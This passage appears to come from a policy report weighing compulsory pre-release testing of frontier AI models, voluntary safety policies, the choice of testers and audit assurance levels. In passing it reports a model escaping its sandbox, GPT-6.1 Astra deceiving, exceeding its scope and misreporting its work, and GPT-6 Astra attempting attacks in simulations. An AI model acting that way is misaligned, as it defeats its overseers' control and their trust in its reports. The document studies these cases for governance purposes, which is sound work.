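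Requiring assessments throughout a model's life could reveal a capability jump during training or after an upgrade. But the act sets no interval between assessments, and the fine is trivial for any company that can afford to train a model above the threshold. The minister's power to order a company to correct a violation is a stronger tool than the fine, but officials must first find out that an assessment was missing or inadequate.

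## Should testing be required by law, and who should do it?

Most governments still let AI companies decide how to test a new model. Supporters of compulsory testing want to take that decision away from the companies. Most opponents agree that testing is useful but doubt that lawmakers can specify good tests or that officials should influence which models people can use.

### Why make testing compulsory?

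A company that delays a model to test it may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. In late November, OpenAI's leaders said that pausing work on their most capable models had hurt them competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). They proposed requiring every developer to show that its safeguards were adequate before exceeding agreed limits on capability, but didn't specify the first limit or how to pass the check. A law could bind every company in a country, so none would fall behind a domestic competitor by testing properly.

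Competition can also gradually weaken companies' promises. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies' policies measure risk relative to competitors. If one company releases a riskier model, the others can point to it to justify doing the same.

A dangerous model can also harm people who never chose to use it. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, an expected cost of $100 million. If the developer would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, its own expected cost is only $20 million. It would lose money by spending $50 million on a test that removed the risk, even though the test would save society twice what it cost. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, raises a similar concern in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026). He wants to ensure that AI companies make decisions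 in the public interest.

The calculation depends on how well the test works. A test that catches the danger only 30% of the time reduces the expected damage by $30 million, so it isn't worth $50 million. Lawmakers could instead require developers to insure against the damage, which would give insurers a reason to find out which tests work. But insurers have been asking governments whether they can exclude AI risks from their policies, according to Brundage and colleagues, so insurance may not be available when it is most needed.

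Supporters also point out that the law already requires safety checks on other products. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie writes that Britain has "stronger safety standards for sandwiches than for AI models". He wants mandatory testing before release and argues that it would require little more of most companies than the voluntary principles they accepted in Seoul. Even if the law added little to those principles, it would stop companies from dropping their promises, as Anthropic did with some of its own in February.

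The comparison with sandwiches is weaker when applied to the tests themselves. Food inspectors know which bacteria to look for and how many are dangerous, but nobody has an equally clear limit for how skilled at cyberattacks a model can be before it is dangerous.

### How well have voluntary promises worked?

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' published safety policies on 65 weighted criteria. They published a score for each company on each criterion, with their reasons and suggestions for improvement. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

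| Part of the policy | Median score | Score if a company matched the best on every criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. Most companies could therefore promise much more without inventing new practices. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Many policies use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

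The scoring involves judgement and compares a young industry with others that have had decades of practice. Because it covers only written promises, it supports setting minimum standards for the policies more strongly than it supports compulsory testing itself. The results matter most for laws like California's, which let companies choose most of the content of their policies.

OpenAI has since shown voluntary restraint twice. In August 2026 it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October.

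GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But according to Kanchwala (2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*), it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Associated Press reported that it had also become more persistent in completing tasks (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), which a test of ability alone might have counted as progress.

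The decision shows that a company's own tests can stop a valuable launch, but it is weaker evidence that companies will always act this way. OpenAI announced it a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump, so political pressure may have contributed. OpenAI also chose the tests and the pass mark. The public can't work out that mark just from knowing that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had attempted attacks on outsiders in 32% of UK AISI's simulated runs.

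The public also hears when a company cancels a launch, but may never learn that another launch went ahead despite similar results. No American testing law would have stopped a competitor from releasing the same model. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Should disclosure come first?

In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), John Bailey argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because AI "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". Companies would have to publish their safety policies and report incidents, but could change their tests as the technology developed.

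Past attempts at regulation support him. Leicht recalls in *A Moving Target* that the drafters of the EU's AI Act repeatedly targeted the technology of the day, which then changed. The Institute for Law and AI describes a related problem, "governance misspecification," in which a law uses a measurable stand-in for what its drafters care about and the stand-in stops working.

Compute thresholds can miss capable models as algorithms improve. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, algorithms often become twice as efficient every 16 months. At that rate, after four years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using an eighth of the compute, well below California's threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose applying the law to large developers instead of particular models.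 That would cover an efficient model from a large company, but not one from a small company.

These are strong arguments against writing a benchmark or token budget into a statute. They are weaker arguments against requiring tests at all, because a law can require current best practice and let experts update the details, as the EU's does. Such a general duty is harder to enforce, and companies are less sure what will satisfy it. But a law that requires only disclosure leaves a larger gap, because a company that hasn't tested its newest model has no results to disclose.

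Other critics would rather regulate how people use AI. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (2026), Howell argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing those of frontier models, and that developers can't do it alone. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, also prefers to apply existing laws within each industry. A health regulator can set rules for a hospital that buys an unreliable diagnostic tool, but those rules do little about a criminal who uses a model to attack the hospital. Rules for users can therefore supplement tests of the underlying model but can't replace them.

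### Acting too early or too late

Scott Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describe an "evidence dilemma" in *Trust but Verify* (2026). Lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act before they understand the risks, but if they wait for clear evidence, people may suffer serious harm first.

Singer and colleagues propose an approach that takes its name from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Companies would design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies would then verify the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues regard California's SB 53 as a first step, and want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure serious incidents are reported to it.

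Capability jumps make the dilemma worse. When abilities grow gradually, lawmakers can learn from small incidents, which are likely to come before large ones. After a jump, the first clear evidence of danger might be a disaster. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build the capacity to regulate AI now, because building it is slow and there may not be enough time left once the uncertainty resolves. This seems right for hiring and training testers, who would be useful under almost any future law.

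Verification gives officials better information, but not necessarily the power to act on it. Even if California confirmed that a company's internal model could disable a power grid, SB 53 wouldn't let the state stop the company from releasing the model.

A legislature could pass a testing law now but have it take effect only when specified evidence appears. For example, testing might become compulsory once two independent evaluators found that any company's model had crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities. Lawmakers would avoid imposing immature tests today and wouldn't have to start drafting a law after the evidence appeared. They would still need to define the evidence in advance, which is difficult for abilities that no one has thought to test.

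### What could go wrong with compulsory tests?

Compulsory tests could give people false confidence. Suppose 10 new models are dangerous, and monitoring after release catches five of them in time and misses the other five. If a compulsory test catches six of the 10, and monitoring catches half of the remaining four, only two are missed. But if companies and officials stop monitoring models that pass the test, all four are missed, only one fewer than with no test. If the test catches only four and monitoring stops, six are missed, which is worse than having no test.

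This supports Governor Newsom's worry about false security, but only if people become less careful after a model passes. A law could reduce that danger by requiring continued monitoring and the publication of each result with its limitations. It could also have experts update the required methods at least once a year, since companies might otherwise keep running an obsolete test just to comply.

The most obvious drawback of mandatory testing is delay. Anthropic released new versions of Fable at intervals of 84 and then 69 days, so four weeks of testing, the example in the EU's code, would take up between a third and two-fifths of the time between versions. Useful medical or defensive tools would arrive later. Testers could shorten the wait by starting on earlier snapshots of the model, as Anthropic does, and then checking whether the final version differs.

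The same tests would take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. A programme that costs $5 million a year takes 0.05% of revenue at a company earning $10 billion, but 10% at one earning $50 million. The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026), which discusses regulation in general, warns that complex rules can act as a "protective moat" around established businesses. The strictest duties in California's law apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the Reason Foundation sees this narrow scope as one of the law's strengths.

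However, small companies can acquire dangerous abilities from larger ones, for example by training on a larger model's outputs (distillation) or by fine-tuning a model with published weights. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* would therefore start with the 10 to 12 biggest developers, then extend the requirement if a mid-sized developer demonstrated a dangerous ability, someone released a highly capable open model, or there was documented misuse. This is a reasonable compromise, although coverage would expand only after a new risk had appeared.

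The arguments for an exemption from testing and for a stricter rule are both strongest for developers that publish their models' weights. These developers may earn little from a model they give away, so a test is harder to afford. But they can't withdraw the model after a mistake, which makes testing before release more valuable. Public funding would make these tests more affordable without exempting the developers from them.

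A national law can't control what developers do abroad. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin (2026) considers it broadly feasible for a country to regulate how people use AI at home, but much harder to regulate development at the global frontier. A developer might withhold its model from a country with demanding tests, or publish the weights elsewhere for anyone to download. The risk of losing access is greatest for small markets and looks smaller for the EU, where most of the relevant companies have signed the code. The most dramatic loss of access so far followed the export controls the US government imposed on Fable 5 in June, not a foreign testing law.

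The shortage of public testers is a serious obstacle, but a manageable number of teams might be enough. If the law covers 5 to 15 companies and each releases four models a year, the government would have to test 20 to 60 models annually. Suppose each model needs three specialist teams, for biology, cyber skills and loss of control. If each team spends 20 days on a model and works 230 days a year, the government would need roughly 6 to 16 teams in total. It would need more if it also tested internal models or if companies released several models at once.

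### Do medicines and aircraft make a good comparison?

Governments already require proof of safety before companies can sell complicated products such as medicines and aircraft. Governments don't have to do the testing themselves. Drug companies usually run or pay for the clinical trials, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results. The Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft makers' staff do much of the certification work under its supervision.

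The comparison with drug trials is weaker on what counts as success. Drug researchers can count how many patients recover with and without the drug, but people testing a model for danger have to predict what skilled attackers might do with it, including with methods nobody has invented yet.

The comparison with drug approval is weakest on how quickly products change. A pill approved this year will contain the same chemical next year, whereas a developer may update a model within weeks. The FDA aims to review most new drugs within 10 months of accepting the application. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, the newest models at the end of such a review would have about six times as much as those at the start. The GW Regulatory Studies Center, at George Washington University, similarly argues, in relation to the EU's AI Act, that general-purpose AI is more like a service than a product.

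Even in aviation, a product that changes after its safety assessment can be deadly. Boeing's original safety analysis for the 737 MAX assumed that new flight-control software could move part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, but the version Boeing sold could move it by 2.5 degrees at a time. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The aircraft had passed compulsory certification, but the process had not fully accounted for the software's greater power.

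The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices agree in advance which changes they can make without fresh approval. A similar law on frontier models might allow small updates if scores stayed within an agreed range at the same compute budget, and require a full assessment if they didn't. A capability jump would fall outside the range and trigger the assessment, provided the tests could detect it. For general-purpose models, the range would also need to cover conduct, since GPT-6.1 Astra's main problems were deception and exceeding its instructions.

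### Who should run the tests?

| Tester | Access | Skill | Independence and conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Complete, from early training onwards | Knows the model best | Profits from releasing it |
| Private evaluator | Depends on a contract unless the law guarantees it | Often strong in a few fields | May depend on the developer for future work |
| Government body | By consent in the US and Britain, by legal power in the EU | Can use secret information about threats, but struggles to recruit | Doesn't need the developer's money, but may have political aims |

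Developers have to run many of the tests themselves, because nobody else can test every snapshot during training. But a company that tests its own model can choose an easy method or explain away a bad result without anyone noticing.

Private evaluators can check those choices. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with good access can also correct false alarms, because they have time to repeat tests and understand the model's context. However, their visits take up the developer's staff time, and evaluators who work for several companies could carry confidential knowledge from one to another.

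AI companies usually pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to avoid upsetting them. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and standard contracts that keep companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also call for other ways of paying auditors. For example, every developer could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors.

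The waiting periods would be hard to enforce in such a small field. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. This illustrates how often the same people move between companies, government and the groups that advise on regulation, though it doesn't mean these three people's work was biased.

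Government testers would not depend on developers for income, and they can use classified knowledge of how hostile states operate. The main worry is what officials might do with the results. Londono (2026) writes in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, which could threaten free expression. The restrictions in June support his concern. However, the government imposed them without a testing law, so avoiding such a law doesn't protect companies. A good law might protect them better by requiring published criteria, a deadline and the right to appeal to a court.

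Another option is an industry body that would test models before release. Leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were considering one in September, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could pay higher salaries than a government agency and change its methods faster.

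The testing body could also set the standards too low, because the companies it tested would have helped to design it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) argues that early design choices will decide whether the regulator works. Neely writes in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026) that proposals by a regulated company "tend to set the bar where the proposer can clear it". Companies should therefore advise on the standards, but government should approve them.

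The work divides fairly naturally among the three kinds of tester. Developers can run frequent tests from early in training, private evaluators can check the most important results, and a government body can approve the standards and retest some models itself. It doesn't need to retest them all. If it chooses one model in five at random, a company that understates the danger of five models has a 67% chance of having at least one of them retested.

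### How much should an auditor take on trust?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves, since two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole organisation rather than mainly a particular system.

Suppose a company claims that none of its models can complete more than nine steps of a simulated 20-step cyberattack. An AAL-1 auditor might test the model the company provides and confirm the result without discovering that staff were using a stronger one. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as the minimum for frontier AI generally. It defines frontier AI as systems less than about a year behind the best.

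An AAL-2 auditor would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company. In this example, the auditor might check internal records and interview staff to find out whether the company had a stronger model. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-2 seems the better minimum for a law concerned with capability jumps, because the largest jump may be in a model the company hasn't released.

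AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require even stronger evidence. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, perhaps by accounting for all the computing hardware on which it could have trained a hidden model. Neither level is feasible yet, so companies could not comply with a law that required them now. The paper suggests funding research and trial audits first.

Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out evaluations or audits and would gain work if governments adopted its proposals. That is a reason to examine the details carefully, but the levels are useful even to a sceptic because they make it harder for a company to present a limited check as a thorough one.

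An audit at a higher level doesn't stay valid for longer. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. A finding based on the assumption that no internal model could complete more than nine steps would lapse on the day a new model completed 14. The developer would have to monitor its models closely enough to notice, and tell the auditor.
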